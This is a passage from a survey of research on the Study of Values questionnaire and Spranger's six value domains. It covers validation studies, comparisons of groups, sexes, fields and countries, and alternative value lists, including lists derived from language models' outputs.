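Statman's experiment, also from 1970, used a choice closer to the kind that is supposed to reveal values. He asked business students and social workers to decide which of two people dying of kidney disease would get the only available treatment machine. Across six case histories, he varied how industrious and how materially successful the patients were. The business students systematically saved the more successful patient, while the social workers paid no consistent attention to success and tried to spare a family the greatest hardship. Sidanius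 reports that participants' scores on the Study of Values were related to their decisions.

No one's life depended on these answers. The difference between the groups could also come from professional habit, because social workers are trained to think about families. The experiment still has an advantage over grades, because the two aims led to different choices and respondents had to follow one.

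### Recognizing words

In 1948 Leo Postman, Jerome Bruner and Elliott McGinnies tried to show that values affect what people see. *Personal values and visual thresholds in a complex recognition task* (MacDonald, 1959) describes the experiment and the argument that followed. Twenty-five students took the Study of Values and then looked at 36 words, six for each domain, through a device that showed each word for a fraction of a second. The experimenters measured how long each word had to be visible before the student recognized it. Students needed less time to recognize words from the domains they ranked high.

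Haigh and Fiske repeated the experiment in 1952 and got the same result. They also had the students rank the 36 words by preference, and this ranking predicted recognition better than the questionnaire did.

Davis Howes and Richard Solomon offered a simpler explanation. They had found that the time people need to recognize a word falls roughly with the logarithm of how often it appears in print. A religious student has presumably read and said "hymn" more often than other students, so she would recognize it sooner through practice, even if her values didn't affect her eyesight.

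If this explanation is right, values should matter for rare words and hardly at all for common ones. Ten extra encounters with a word make a large difference to somebody who has met it only ten times before, but almost none to somebody who has met it ten thousand times. Solomon and Howes tested this with a list of rare words and a list of common ones. As they expected, the difference between people's highest and lowest domains was clear for the rare words and only slight for the common ones.

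Postman and Schneider found much the same pattern in the same year but interpreted it differently. They thought that rare words take longer to recognize, which gives a person's values more time to have an effect. In 1954, Eisdorfer used fairly common words and concluded that values had no effect. Yet 18 of his 24 correlations in the brief-exposure test were positive, which would happen by chance about once in a hundred times. He attributed this to guessing. MacDonald suspects that the brief exposures were harder and that values have more effect on harder tasks.

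The dispute about perception matters less for ranking values. General word frequency is the same for every student, so it cannot explain why each student does better with words from her favourite domains, unless the popular domains had the most common words. To explain this, Solomon and Howes had to assume that people use the words of their preferred domains more often. If that is true, the questionnaire has detected something about what these students read and talk about, which is evidence for its validity. The evidence is strongest for the top and bottom of a ranking, because the differences with rare words appeared at the extremes.

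### Twenty years later

A value that organizes a person's life should last longer than two months. *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values* (Lubinski, 1996) reports on 203 people who took the questionnaire at thirteen and again at thirty-three. As children, they had been in the top 1 per cent for intellectual ability.

The study measured stability by domain and by person. For each domain, it tested whether the people who scored higher than others at thirteen still did so at thirty-three, and the six correlations averaged .37. For each person, it compared the profile of six scores at the two ages, and these 203 correlations had a mean of .30 and a median of .39. The mean is lower than the median because some people's profiles changed drastically, and in some cases probably almost reversed.

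Chance error in the scores doesn't explain much of this change. If the questionnaire had a reliability of .90 at both ages, perfectly stable values would have produced correlations of about .90. Thirteen-year-olds may well answer less reliably than adults, but hardly by enough to lower the correlation to .37.

People's top domain was more stable than these figures suggest. Twenty years later, it was more likely than chance to be either the same domain or a neighbouring one. Lubinski's further analyses grouped the theoretical, economic and political domains as neighbours for males, and the aesthetic, social and religious domains for females. For example, a boy who put knowledge first might put business first as a man. Counting neighbours makes a match easier to get. However, the participants were clever thirteen-year-olds, who were likely to change more as they grew up than most people who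 take the test.

Values also seem to shift during college. At Reed College in 1936, theoretical and aesthetic scores were higher among 70 seniors than among 72 second-year students. Elizabeth Duffy thought that college changes students' values. But the two groups were different people, so the gap could also have appeared because students who cared less about knowledge and beauty had left.

### Groups, individuals and the separate domains

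Much of what psychologists know about values comes from this one questionnaire. Pack warned in 1973 that serious doubts about its validity therefore apply to much of that knowledge too. The doubts matter more for some uses of the questionnaire than for others.

The safest use of the questionnaire is to compare two groups on the same domain. If one person's score is off by about 2.5 points by chance, the average of a hundred people is off by only about a quarter of a point. Shared misreadings also cancel out in the comparison, as long as tired people in both groups choose the scenery equally often. These misreadings still distort a ranking of the six domains within one group, so a published group ranking is less certain than a published difference between groups, even when both come from the same answers.

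The evidence supports interpreting large gaps between a person's scores, but not the exact order of their values. It certainly doesn't support using the scores to choose between two applicants for a college place or a job.

The questionnaire also measures some domains better than others. Butler (1940), in *The social psychology of values*, judged the religious and aesthetic types the most satisfactory and the social values the least. That still seems about right for the first edition, provided that "religious" means fairly conventional religion. The ratings, the grades and many of the interviews support the theoretical scores. Economic and political scores are reliable, but the gap between them should be wide before it is taken to show that someone prefers one to the other. Social scores from the 1931 edition deserve little trust, but those from 1951 onwards are a usable measure of altruism.

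A careers adviser could reasonably tell Marta from her scores that she cares much less about power than about knowledge or other people. To find out whether she puts her patients before her rocks, he would do better to ask what she did the last time she had to choose between them.

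## Comparing groups of people

The Study of Values works better for comparing groups than for describing one person. Psychologists have used it to compare men with women, engineers with lawyers, and first-year students with seniors. Many of the differences are large, but their causes are usually harder to identify because the groups tend to differ in several ways at once.

### Men and women in the American norms

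Norms are the average scores of a large reference group, which researchers use to decide whether another group's scores are high or low. The norms in the 1960 manual come from 2,489 men and 1,289 women at American colleges. *Business Administration Students in Five Canadian Universities* (Hurka, 1980) reprints them with their standard deviations, shown here in brackets. The last column gives the standardized difference, *d*, which is the gap between the men's and women's averages divided by a standard deviation (here, the typical one for the two sexes). A positive *d* means men scored higher.

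| Domain | Men | Women | Gap | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 43.75 (7.34) | 35.75 (7.19) | +8.00 | 1.10 |
| Economic | 42.78 (7.92) | 37.87 (7.30) | +4.91 | 0.64 |
| Aesthetic | 35.09 (8.49) | 42.67 (8.34) | −7.58 | −0.90 |
| Social | 37.09 (7.03) | 42.03 (7.02) | −4.94 | −0.70 |
| Political | 42.94 (6.64) | 37.84 (6.23) | +5.10 | 0.79 |
| Religious | 38.20 (9.32) | 43.81 (9.40) | −5.61 | −0.60 |

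The two rankings are almost the reverse of each other. The men's order is theoretical, political, economic, religious, social, aesthetic, and the women's is religious, aesthetic, social, economic, political, theoretical. The differences are large by the standards of psychology, but the men's and women's scores still overlap a lot. If the scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen woman will have a higher theoretical score than a randomly chosen man about 22% of the time.

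The manual's combined norm gives the men's and women's averages equal weight, although about two thirds of the students were men. Religious values rank first in this norm, at 41.01. If every student counts equally, the political, economic and theoretical domains lead with 41.2, 41.1 and 41.0, and the religious domain drops to fourth with 40.1. Either calculation is legitimate, but anyone who reports that American students put religion first should say which one they used.

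### From twelve averages to two rankings

In 1978 Hurka gave the questionnaire to 513 business students at five universities in the Canadian prairies. The comparison below is between the 349 men in this group and the norms for men. The two sets of six averages add up to 239.81 and 239.85, close enough to 240 to rule out a serious misprint.

| Domain | Business men | Place | Men's norm | Place | Gap | *d* |
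|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 41.69 | 3 | 43.75 | 1 | −2.06 | −0.28 |
| Economic | 48.49 | 1 | 42.78 | 3 | +5.71 | 0.72 |
| Aesthetic | 35.20 | 5 | 35.09 | 6 | +0.11 | 0.01 |
| Social | 37.69 | 4 | 37.09 | 5 | +0.60 | 0.09 |
| Political | 46.50 | 2 | 42.94 | 2 | +3.56 | 0.54 |
| Religious | 30.24 | 6 | 38.20 | 4 | −7.96 | −0.85 |

(Here *d* is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the norm group.)

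Ranks alone give a poor idea of how the groups differ. The social and aesthetic domains each rank one place higher among the business students, although their scores are practically the same in both groups, because the religious domain is below them in that group and above them in the other. The political domain ranks second in both groups, although its scores differ by more than half a standard deviation. A comparison should therefore report the differences in scores first and then the ranks.

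Some places also rest on very little within a single group. In the men's norms the political domain beats the economic by 0.16 of a point. The chance error in that gap is about 0.18, even with 2,489 men, so the two domains are tied for practical purposes. The theoretical domain beats the political by 0.81, which is nearly four times its chance error and therefore probably not an accident. But it is still a small gap. Individual men differ so much that only about 53 per cent of them would put the theoretical domain above the political, and the other 47 per cent would do the opposite. (Both calculations use the correlations in the manual and assume normal curves.)

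Hurka's study of five business schools includes an even closer result. The students' average scores put the domains in the same order at every school, with theoretical third and social fourth, and Hurka notes this uniformity. At one school, with 98 students, the theoretical average was 39.10 and the social average was 39.07. If one student there had given 3 points to helping and 0 to knowledge on one question, instead of the reverse, the order would have changed.

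### When a low score only reflects a high one

The 164 women in Hurka's sample scored 2.05 points lower than the women's norm in the social domain. The difference is statistically significant, and it is tempting to conclude that women who study business care less about other people. But the six scores have a constant total, so they would be exactly the same if we added the same amount to how much these women care about every domain. Their gaps from the norm were:

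| | Theoretical | Economic | Aesthetic | Social | Political | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in scores | +2.16 | +7.65 | −1.41 | −2.05 | +4.78 | −11.16 |
| The same gaps plus 2.05 | +4.21 | +9.70 | +0.64 | 0 | +6.83 | −9.11 |

In the second row, the business students care about other people as much as other women do, and they care more about usefulness, power and knowledge. The scores give no reason to prefer the first row to the second, so the social score may be low only because the economic and political scores are high.

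The low religious score is harder to explain unless these women cared less about religion than other women did. If they cared about it equally, we would have to add 11.16 to the gaps in all six domains, and they would then care far more than other women about each of the other five, by between 9 and 19 points. This is possible but much less plausible.

The drop in religious scores may have had nothing to do with studying business. Hurka compared students tested in 1978 with norms published in 1960, and Canadians with Americans. He had no figures for Canadian students in general, so he assumed that the two countries were similar enough, and he defended the old norms because many other researchers had used them. Using the same norms makes studies easier to compare, but these were still eighteen years old. If students of every kind had become less religious in that time, a group of Canadian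 history students might have shown much the same drop. Testing students from other faculties at the same universities in the same year would have shown whether the drop was specific to business students.

Hurka's comparison for the whole sample is also distorted because men made up 68 per cent of his business students, while the combined norm weights the sexes equally. He found significant differences in all six domains. When we give the norm the same proportion of men as his sample, the aesthetic gap shrinks from −1.68 to −0.31 and the social gap from −1.14 to −0.25, while the economic, political and religious gaps remain large. The theoretical gap changes direction, from +0.73 to −0.71. Hurka had suggested that business students' higher theoretical scores might come from the growth of quantitative methods and computer science in the curriculum, but after this adjustment the sample as a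 whole no longer scores higher than the norm. The women did score above their own norm, and the men scored below theirs.

### Fields of study

Harris's 1934 study avoided some of these problems because all 338 students attended the same university, Lehigh. According to Sidanius, students in medicine, chemical engineering and teaching had the highest theoretical scores, and those in law, business and engineering had the highest political scores. The engineers had the lowest aesthetic scores. Law and medical students had the lowest religious scores, but Harris found no reliable differences in that domain, so their low ranking could be due to chance.

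In Schaefer's 1936 results from Reed College, literature students and history students preferred the aesthetic domain to the economic. Fifteen psychology students preferred the theoretical to the economic, natural scientists preferred the theoretical to the political, and students of politics and economics put the social above the religious. These preferences seem plausible, but each is a comparison of two domains within one group, so they don't show that the groups differed from one another. Reed students in general scored higher in the theoretical and aesthetic domains than the students in Cantril and Allport's 1933 review, so the literature students' preference for the aesthetic over the economic may have been common across the college.

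One early study found no relation between students' values and the group they belonged to. In 1933 Ford gave the questionnaire to 465 first-year students at a college of commerce, a college of liberal arts and a teachers' college, along with a specially selected group of future teachers. The result held even after Ford took account of sex, intelligence, religion and high school size. Sidanius, who had seen only an abstract, calls the result very atypical and does not try to explain it.

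Ford's study was larger than Harris's, so it deserves more weight than an exception usually gets. Its result has at least two possible explanations. The 1931 edition may have been too imprecise to detect modest differences, particularly in the social domain, but Harris found differences with the same edition. The other possibility is that Ford's students had only just arrived. If four years of accounting make people value usefulness, first-year commerce students should resemble other students, as Ford's did. Hurka's results do not fit this explanation, because his first-year business students ranked the six domains in the same order as the fourth-years, with economic values already at the top.

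Other evidence suggests that people's values lead them towards a field before the field can change those values. Duffy and Crissy gave their 108 first-year students at Sarah Lawrence College a second test, the Strong Vocational Interest Blank, which compares a person's likes and dislikes with those of people already in an occupation. Women whose interests resembled those of lawyers tended to have high economic and political scores. Interests like those of physicians went with high theoretical scores, those of artists with high aesthetic scores, and those of nurses with high social scores. None of these students had practised law or medicine. Ford's result is hard to explain on this view, and a study that followed the same people from school into their careers would be better evidence than many more comparisons of faculties.

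Men and women who choose the same field can also rank the values more similarly than men and women in general. In the norms, the two sexes' rankings are nearly opposite, but the men and women in Hurka's sample agreed on four of the six places: economic first, political second, social fourth and religious last. The men put the theoretical domain third and the aesthetic fifth, while the women did the reverse. But the women scored about 6 points higher than the men in the aesthetic domain, so the rankings make the two groups look more alike than they were.

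### Occupations and ways of life

Studies of working adults mostly match expectations. In 1938 Anderson tested 26 secretaries of the Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) and found that religious and social values dominated. Gable found that New York business executives gave more weight to the theoretical, economic and political domains than to the other three. Statman had business students and social workers choose between two kidney patients, and the two groups differed in the same general way.

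Schroeder (1956), in *Personality Patterns of Advanced Protestant Theology Students and Physical Science Students*, compared 55 graduate students of theology with 45 graduate students in physics, chemistry, mathematics and engineering. Their values differed significantly. This was expected, since several of the questions are about sermons, scripture and careers in the church. The comparison is therefore useful mainly as a check that the questionnaire can distinguish two groups already known to differ. The theology students came from Anderson, Oberlin and Chicago, while the science students all came from Michigan State, so some of the difference could be between universities.

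Admissions policies can also produce such differences. Schroeder cites a survey of 52 theological schools, three of which were using the Study of Values. If a school prefers applicants with high religious scores, its students will have high religious scores, whatever it teaches them. Hurka also expected business schools to start considering applicants' values. In any later study, those students' scores would partly reflect the admissions policy.

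In 1971 Blois compared 196 hippie parents with 147 other parents on the American west coast. The hippies scored higher in the aesthetic and social domains, and lower in the economic and, less clearly, the theoretical. On a separate questionnaire about bringing up children, they were more permissive and reported more warmth and communication with their children. The value scores are plausible, but the low economic score is close to true by definition, because people become hippies partly by turning away from conventional careers. The small difference in theoretical scores might also come entirely from the hippies giving more points to the aesthetic and social domains, which left fewer for the theoretical.

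None of these averages describes a typical member of the group. Weick's 1970 study of the Arizona Cooperative Extension Service, which gives practical advice to farmers and households, shows how much values can vary within a single workplace. The economic domain came first for 27 per cent of the staff, the political for 15 per cent, the theoretical for 14 per cent and the aesthetic for 7 per cent. The social domain came first for none of them, which is surprising for people whose job is to help others. The remaining staff, about 37 per cent, put the religious domain first or had a tie for first place. Any single ranking would therefore be wrong about the top value of most of the staff.

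The same is true of Hurka's business students. The men's religious scores were their lowest as a group, averaging 30.24 with a standard deviation of 10.11. If those scores followed a normal curve, about one man in six would still score above 40, the average for all six domains. If we picked one of these men and a man from the general norms at random, the man from the general norms would have the higher economic score about three times in ten.

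### Changes during college

Researchers have long disagreed about whether college changes people's values. Hurka describes two large reviews, in which Jacob (1957) concluded that college had little effect, and Feldman and Newcomb (1969) found that values did change. The most consistent findings were that students near the end of their studies had higher aesthetic scores and lower religious scores than first-year students.

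In 1938 Whitely found the same pattern, though a slight one, among 168 students at Franklin and Marshall College. Duffy read his results as showing a general rise in aesthetic, social and theoretical scores and a fall in economic, political and religious scores. Because the six scores always add up to the same total, at most five of these changes are independent.

Nearly all such studies compare different people in different years of college, as the one at Reed did. This can be misleading, because the groups may differ even if no student's values have changed. Hurka's second-year business students had higher religious and aesthetic scores than his first-years, and lower theoretical, economic and political scores. But the third-years were again less religious and more political than the second-years, and the first-years and fourth-years did not differ significantly in any domain. It is more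 likely that the 120 second-years happened to be a slightly unusual group than that students became more religious one year and less religious the next. Hurka rightly warns that only a study following the same students could show that anyone had changed.

Even that would not prove that college was responsible, because people between eighteen and twenty-two change for many reasons. Researchers would also need to follow people of the same age who went to work instead.

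### Comparisons between countries

Countries are harder to compare than faculties, partly because rankings in different countries are often similar. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used a different list of values to compare representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, schoolteachers from 56 and college students from 54. Concern for the people close to one was consistently among the most important values and power among the least important. In 83 per cent of the samples, the ranking had a correlation of at least .80 with a common ranking for all the nations. So we learn very little about Singapore from finding that people there put kindness above power. Schwartz and Bardi conclude that researchers should look at how far a group departs from the common ranking.

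No such worldwide ranking exists for Spranger's six domains, and most comparisons use the American norms instead. The table shows these norms beside results from the Canadian business students and from the Saudi education students whom Sufyan and colleagues tested in Arabic.

| Group | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| American men, 1960 norms | Theoretical | Political | Aesthetic |
| American women, 1960 norms | Religious | Aesthetic | Theoretical |
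| Canadian business students, 1978 | Economic | Political | Religious |
| Saudi education students, 2024–25 | Religious | Theoretical | Aesthetic |

In the norms, the Western samples of men and women differ from each other at least as much as either differs from the Saudi students. The aesthetic domain comes last in the Saudi ranking, and also in the American norms if we reweight them to match the Saudi sample's proportion of men, about 63 per cent. The religious domain's first place in the Saudi ranking is more informative, because it comes fourth in the reweighted norms, although less than a point behind the leader. But all the Saudi students came from one college of education, and about sixty-five years separate them from the norms.

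Translation also makes groups harder to compare, especially on the religious questions, which Allport and Vernon wrote with American Protestants in mind. One question asks how a businessman could best spend his Sunday: reading serious books, trying to win at golf or racing, going to a concert, or hearing a really good sermon. For an American in 1931, these were all respectable ways to spend a free day. In Saudi Arabia the corresponding day is Friday, and the sermon is part of a communal prayer that Islam requires men to attend. If a translator changes Sunday to Friday, one of the four options becomes a religious duty. If the translator keeps Sunday, the question asks Muslims about a Christian day of worship. In Japan, where weekly sermons are not a usual part of religious life, a deeply religious student might have no reason to choose the sermon.

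The question about whether to regard the Bible as beautiful mythology or as spiritual revelation is worse. If a translator replaced the Bible with the Quran, nearly all Muslim students would give 3 points to the religious answer and none to the aesthetic one, because calling the Quran mythology would offend most of them. If American students split their points evenly on the original, this one question would raise the Muslim students' average religious score by about 1.5 points relative to the Americans' and lower their aesthetic score by the same amount. The gap between the two scores would then change by about 3 points, which is more than the difference between the American women's first and second domains. This would happen even if the Muslim students loved poetry and architecture as much as the American students did.

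The religious answers compete with answers from all five other domains, so a fault in them affects every score. The scoring can also cause problems, because a researcher who uses the American correction figures in another country is still comparing each student with Americans, even if the published table lists students of only one nationality.

Repeating the test doesn't reveal this, because people who interpret a question differently can each still answer it consistently. Doig's method would be more useful. Researchers could ask thirty students in each country why they chose their answers and compare the reasons before comparing the scores.

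The fourth edition, from 2003, partly fixed this problem. Kopelman, Rovenpor and Guan replaced dated wording and made the religious questions less narrowly Christian. That makes the questionnaire fairer to a Muslim or Hindu student who takes it in English, but researchers who use the new questions need new norms. A question that suits all the religions on an American campus may still not suit a country where nearly everyone shares one religion, or where many people take part in the rites of two.

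Japanese psychologists have tried both translating the questionnaire and replacing it. Nobechi and Kimura (1957) applied the Study of Values to Japanese students, and Rodd (1959) examined its use across cultures. Others wrote new questionnaires based on Spranger's theory, two of which Konishi describes in *A Study on Japanese Youths' Response to the Tsujioka & Murayamas' Value Scale*. In 1970 Aoki found four factors, roughly idealistic achievement, pleasure-seeking self-assertion, selfish realism and the pursuit of beauty. In 1998 Sakai, Yamaguchi and Kuno found six, which matched Spranger's domains. This result supports Spranger better than any of the four factor analyses that Sidanius reviews, though researchers who write questions to fit six domains have a good chance of finding six factors. Researchers who write a questionnaire in Japan can ask about religion in terms that Japanese students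 recognise, but they can't compare its scores directly with the American norms.

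## Choosing between the six domains and other lists of values

A researcher can start from another list of values instead of adapting the Study of Values for each new country. The choice matters because a ranking can include only the values on its list. For example, Marta's worry about her rent would count as a concern for security on a list that included security, but under the six domains it could count only as an interest in usefulness, if at all.

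### Rokeach's two sets of eighteen

Rokeach divided values into 18 end states and 18 ways of behaving, and respondents rank the values in each set by importance. *VALCON* lists a comfortable life, wisdom, equality and freedom among the end states, and ambition, honesty and courage among the ways of behaving.

A list this detailed can show differences that the six domains miss. Sidanius reports that Rokeach compared people's rankings with their views on civil-rights demonstrations in the 1960s. Freedom came first or second whatever people thought of the demonstrations. Equality came third among the 10 people who had taken part, sixth among the 320 who sympathised but had not taken part, and eleventh among the 114 who did not sympathise. Two people could have the same scores in Spranger's six domains and still disagree about equality.

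The six domains do sometimes correlate with political attitudes, though asking about equality directly is a better way to learn why people disagree about it. In 1952 Evans gave 169 students at Michigan State College the Study of Values and a scale of antisemitism. The most antisemitic quarter ranked the political and economic domains highest and the aesthetic lowest. The least antisemitic quarter ranked the aesthetic and social domains highest and the political lowest.

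Sidanius still prefers the Study of Values, partly because its scores are more reliable. The average reliability of Rokeach's values is about .65 for the end states and .60 for the ways of behaving, compared with .88 to .90 for the six domains. Both questionnaires take about twenty minutes, but Rokeach said that people find ranking his values difficult and annoying, and they are least consistent about the values they rank in the middle.

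The comparison is a little unfair, because a person ranks each of Rokeach's values once but gives twenty answers for each domain. If a score based on twenty equally good answers has a reliability of .90, a single answer has a reliability of only about .31. Rokeach's single values do well by that rough standard. The domain scores are still more reliable, though, so a person's top domain is more certain than her top value on Rokeach's list.

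Ranking also makes the total constant again, but with 18 values of equal spread this lowers the average correlation between values only to −1/17, or about −.06, compared with −.20 for six domains.

Sidanius's other objection is that Rokeach had no theory to explain his results. If supporters of different politicians differ on "true friendship", Rokeach gives no way to explain why. Spranger's system does allow some predictions, though Sidanius admits that it is more a taxonomy than a theory. In 1970 Feather tested 163 students at Flinders University in Australia. As one would expect from Spranger's system, humanities students ranked "a world of beauty" higher than science students did and "a comfortable life" lower. Contrary to the system, they also ranked "intellectual" higher. Sidanius points out that Rokeach defined the word in his survey as "intelligent, reflective", and suggests that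 the humanities students were responding to "reflective". He may be right, but he came up with this explanation only after the prediction had failed.

### Schwartz's circle

Shalom Schwartz started from Rokeach's 36 values and looked for the broader aims behind them. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) gives short definitions of the ten he settled on:

- **Self-direction:** independent thought and action
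- **Stimulation:** excitement, novelty and challenge
- **Hedonism:** pleasure
- **Achievement:** personal success through demonstrated competence
- **Power:** status, and control over people and resources
- **Security:** safety, harmony and stability
- **Conformity:** holding back from acts that would harm others or break social norms
- **Tradition:** respect for cultural and religious customs
- **Benevolence:** the welfare of people one often meets
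- **Universalism:** understanding and protection for all people and for nature

Schwartz arranged his ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict, so a person who strongly values power will probably care less about universalism. *Whose Values?* (2025) quotes a comparison with the colour circle, in which each colour shades into the next. On this view, the number of values is partly a matter of convenience, and Schwartz later divided the same circle into 19. Spranger's theory has no comparable structure, so it doesn't predict whether someone who loves beauty is more likely to love truth or power.

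Hanel and colleagues see partial overlaps between four of Spranger's domains and values on Schwartz's list: economic with achievement, social with benevolence, political with power, and religious with tradition. The table adds other possible matches based on the definitions.

| Spranger's domain | Nearest in Schwartz | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | No clear match; self-direction in part | Someone can insist on thinking for herself without caring much whether she is right |
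| Economic | Achievement; power over resources | A thrifty farmer may want neither success nor wealth |
| Aesthetic | No clear match | Beauty is not one of the ten values |
| Social | Benevolence; universalism | Benevolence covers only people one often meets, and universalism also covers nature |
| Political | Power | Schwartz includes wealth and prestige |
| Religious | Tradition | A mystic may follow no tradition |

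The economic match is the weakest of the four. A violinist who lives for winning competitions would score high on achievement, but Spranger would not call her economic. Schwartz originally proposed an eleventh value, spirituality, which is closer than tradition to what Spranger meant by "religious". He dropped it because it did not emerge as a separate value when he analysed 40 samples from 20 countries. People may still seek a highest value, but in such different places that their answers have little in common, which Spranger would have expected.

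Spranger has no separate domain for security, conformity, stimulation or hedonism. His economic type provides for the future, which covers part of security. But a person who obeys every rule to avoid upsetting anybody has no obvious place among the six, and neither does a person who changes jobs every year out of boredom.

Schwartz's list, in turn, has no separate value for truth or beauty. His survey includes the item "a world of beauty", but it counts towards universalism, along with protecting the environment. A mathematician and a poet could therefore get similar scores on Schwartz's list, although Spranger would put them in different domains. Because each list lacks values that the other separates out, nobody can convert a ranking on one into a ranking on the other.

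### Holland's types of work

The American psychologist John Holland sorted both people and jobs into six types: realistic, intellectual, social, conventional, enterprising and artistic. He named several influences besides Spranger, but Sidanius notes that every value Holland assigns to a type is one of Spranger's. The intellectual type puts theoretical values first and aesthetic values second, the enterprising type holds political and economic values, and the artistic type holds aesthetic values.

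The types don't match the domains one to one. Machinists are realistic and bookkeepers are conventional, yet both types rank economic values highly and differ mainly in their skills and temperament. There is no religious type, so missionaries count as social, alongside teachers and psychiatrists. A careers adviser may find the types more useful than Spranger's domains, since they describe what people like doing. But an adviser who knows only that someone is the realistic type cannot work out how she ranks the six domains.

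Sidanius thinks that Spranger's and Holland's systems could be merged with a little effort, but one of his own examples suggests that scales with the same name can measure quite different things. In 1953 Iscoe and Lucier gave 90 men in Texas the Study of Values and the Kuder Preference Record, a test of vocational interests. Both tests were reliable, but their theoretical scores correlated at only .20 and their social scores at only .10.

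### An empirical comparison

Hanel and colleagues compared seven value measures, including the 2003 edition of the Study of Values, by how well they predicted behaviour. They gave the measures to 271 psychology students at Cardiff University, along with questions about helping others, mental health and care for the environment.

Hanel and colleagues dropped the Study of Values before the comparison because its best score for internal consistency was .26, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Internal consistency measures how closely the answers for one value agree with one another. They also dropped Rokeach's survey and two measures of cultural values. That left Schwartz's 19 values, a list by the psychologist Valdiney Gouveia, and a short task in which people divide points between themselves and a stranger. The table shows how much of the variation in the students' answers each measure explained,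 adjusted for its number of values.

| Outcome | Schwartz | Gouveia | Dividing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others | 14% | 6% | under 1% |
| Mental health | 16% | 3% | under 1% |
| Care for the environment | 23% | 8% | 2% |

Schwartz's list clearly did best of the three. One of its 19 values is protecting nature, which helped it on the environmental outcomes, because people who say they value nature will also say that they turn off the lights. All the outcomes were self-reports, and none concerned learning or art, where Spranger's list should have an advantage.

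The reliability of .26 still counts against the Study of Values. Psychology students at one university, about nine tenths of them women, probably have fairly similar values, which lowers reliability but cannot easily explain a fall from .90. If chance error had stayed the same, the standard deviation of the scores would have had to shrink from about 8 points to about 3. The long online survey may have tired people, or the new questions may work less well than the old ones. Anyone who plans to use the 2003 edition should test its reliability on a small group first.

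Gouveia's list includes beauty and knowledge, which he groups with maturity as "suprapersonal" values. This group predicted helping better than any of his others. When Hanel and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the values that were individually related to helping, the group explained a little of the variation in helping that Schwartz's values had missed. This suggests that Schwartz's list leaves out something relevant to helping, though the result doesn't separate the contributions of beauty and knowledge.

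### Lists drawn from what language models write

All these lists were meant for people, but Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one for language models in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*. Their approach is based on an old idea in psychology, that a language has words for all the values that matter to its speakers.

They first collected text that models had written and used other models to name the values behind it. After they removed near-duplicates, 123 values remained. They then wrote a question asking for advice about each value, such as whether to help others at great cost to oneself. They put all 123 questions to 33 models, each under 21 different instructions, which gave them 693 "subjects". Another model judged which values each answer supported or opposed. Finally, they looked for values that rose and fell together across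 the subjects, using a close relative of factor analysis, and kept five factors:

- **Social responsibility:** equity, empathy, teamwork
- **Risk-taking:** challenge, boldness, adventure
- **Rule-following:** realism, order, responsibility
- **Self-competence:** confidence, impact, achievement
- **Rationality:** objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic, neutrality

Rationality describes a way of answering more than the love of truth that defines Spranger's theoretical domain. A tax inspector can be objective, logical and neutral without being curious. The values closest to curiosity fall under other factors. "Knowledge" and "comprehension" are grouped with social responsibility, and "scientific progress" with risk-taking. Beauty does not appear in any of the five factors.

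The instructions may partly explain this. One was neutral, 19 told the model to care about a value from Schwartz's longer list, and one concerned animal welfare. None told a model to care about truth or beauty. Values can form a factor only if the subjects differ on them, so the five factors partly reflect differences that Ye and colleagues introduced through the instructions. If they had told some models to pursue truth above all, knowledge and logic might well have fallen under one factor.

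The five factors fit the models' answers better than Schwartz's ten values on the usual index, scoring .68 against .23, where 1 is a perfect fit. But researchers normally want at least .90, and Schwartz's values did slightly better on a second index. The factors also predicted which of two models would be safer in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for the ten values. The study was in English only, and its newest models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, are now well out of date.

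Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) drew the list in *Values in the Wild* from ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They had a model name the values in 308,210 of these conversations and sorted the 3,307 values it found into five groups. Practical values made up 31.4 per cent of all mentions, epistemic values (those to do with knowledge) 22.2, social values 21.4, protective values 13.9 and personal values 11.1. The personal group, the smallest, includes artistic expression and spiritual fulfilment, which correspond to Spranger's aesthetic and religious domains, and pleasure, which he left out.

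Huang and colleagues note that few of the human lists they examined include epistemic values. Spranger's does, which is an advantage for describing models. But the epistemic group includes accuracy and analytical rigour, which, like rationality, don't require a love of truth. The percentages also depend on what people ask for. If more users wanted help with poems, the personal group would grow, even if Claude had not changed.

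### When the six domains are the right list

Six domains are few enough to rank easily, and each is an aim that could organise a whole life, which punctuality or clarity could hardly do. They also have a record going back to 1931, with norms and studies of many occupations. Sidanius recommended the Study of Values "unhesitatingly" in 1974, partly for these reasons.

He was choosing mainly between Spranger's list and Rokeach's, before Schwartz published his. Today the gaps in Spranger's list are harder to justify, the editions with the best reliability figures have dated questions, and there is little recent evidence. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language model psychometrics* that researchers who study models' values use Schwartz's theory most, and their table of the main inventories includes none based on Spranger.

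Schwartz's list also offers far more human data for comparison. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on his ten values. Most of the models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Nobody could make this comparison with the six domains, because no survey of that size has used them.

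Schwartz's list is therefore the safer choice for most new comparisons between countries, or between models and people in general. Spranger's is better when the question is about truth, beauty or usefulness, or when the researcher needs to compare new results with old ones.

| Research question | List that suits it |
|---|---|
| Do these students put knowledge, beauty or usefulness first? | Spranger |
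| How do their scores compare with those of students in 1960? | Spranger, with the 1960 edition |
| Do two political groups disagree about freedom or about equality? | Rokeach |
| How much do safety, obedience, excitement or pleasure matter in different countries? | Schwartz |
| What kind of work would suit this person? | Holland |
| How does the advice of one language model differ from another's? | The five factors of Ye, Zhang and colleagues |
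| Which standards does a model apply in everyday conversations? | The groups of Huang and colleagues |

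## Giving a values questionnaire to a language model

Giving the Study of Values to a language model, as Sufyan and colleagues did in 2026, takes more preparation than giving it to a class. Researchers first have to make about ten decisions about the model, the wording and the scoring, and each can change the ranking. Most of the evidence on how much these decisions matter comes from questionnaires about Schwartz's values, so it applies to Spranger's six domains only by analogy.

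### Choosing the model and the language

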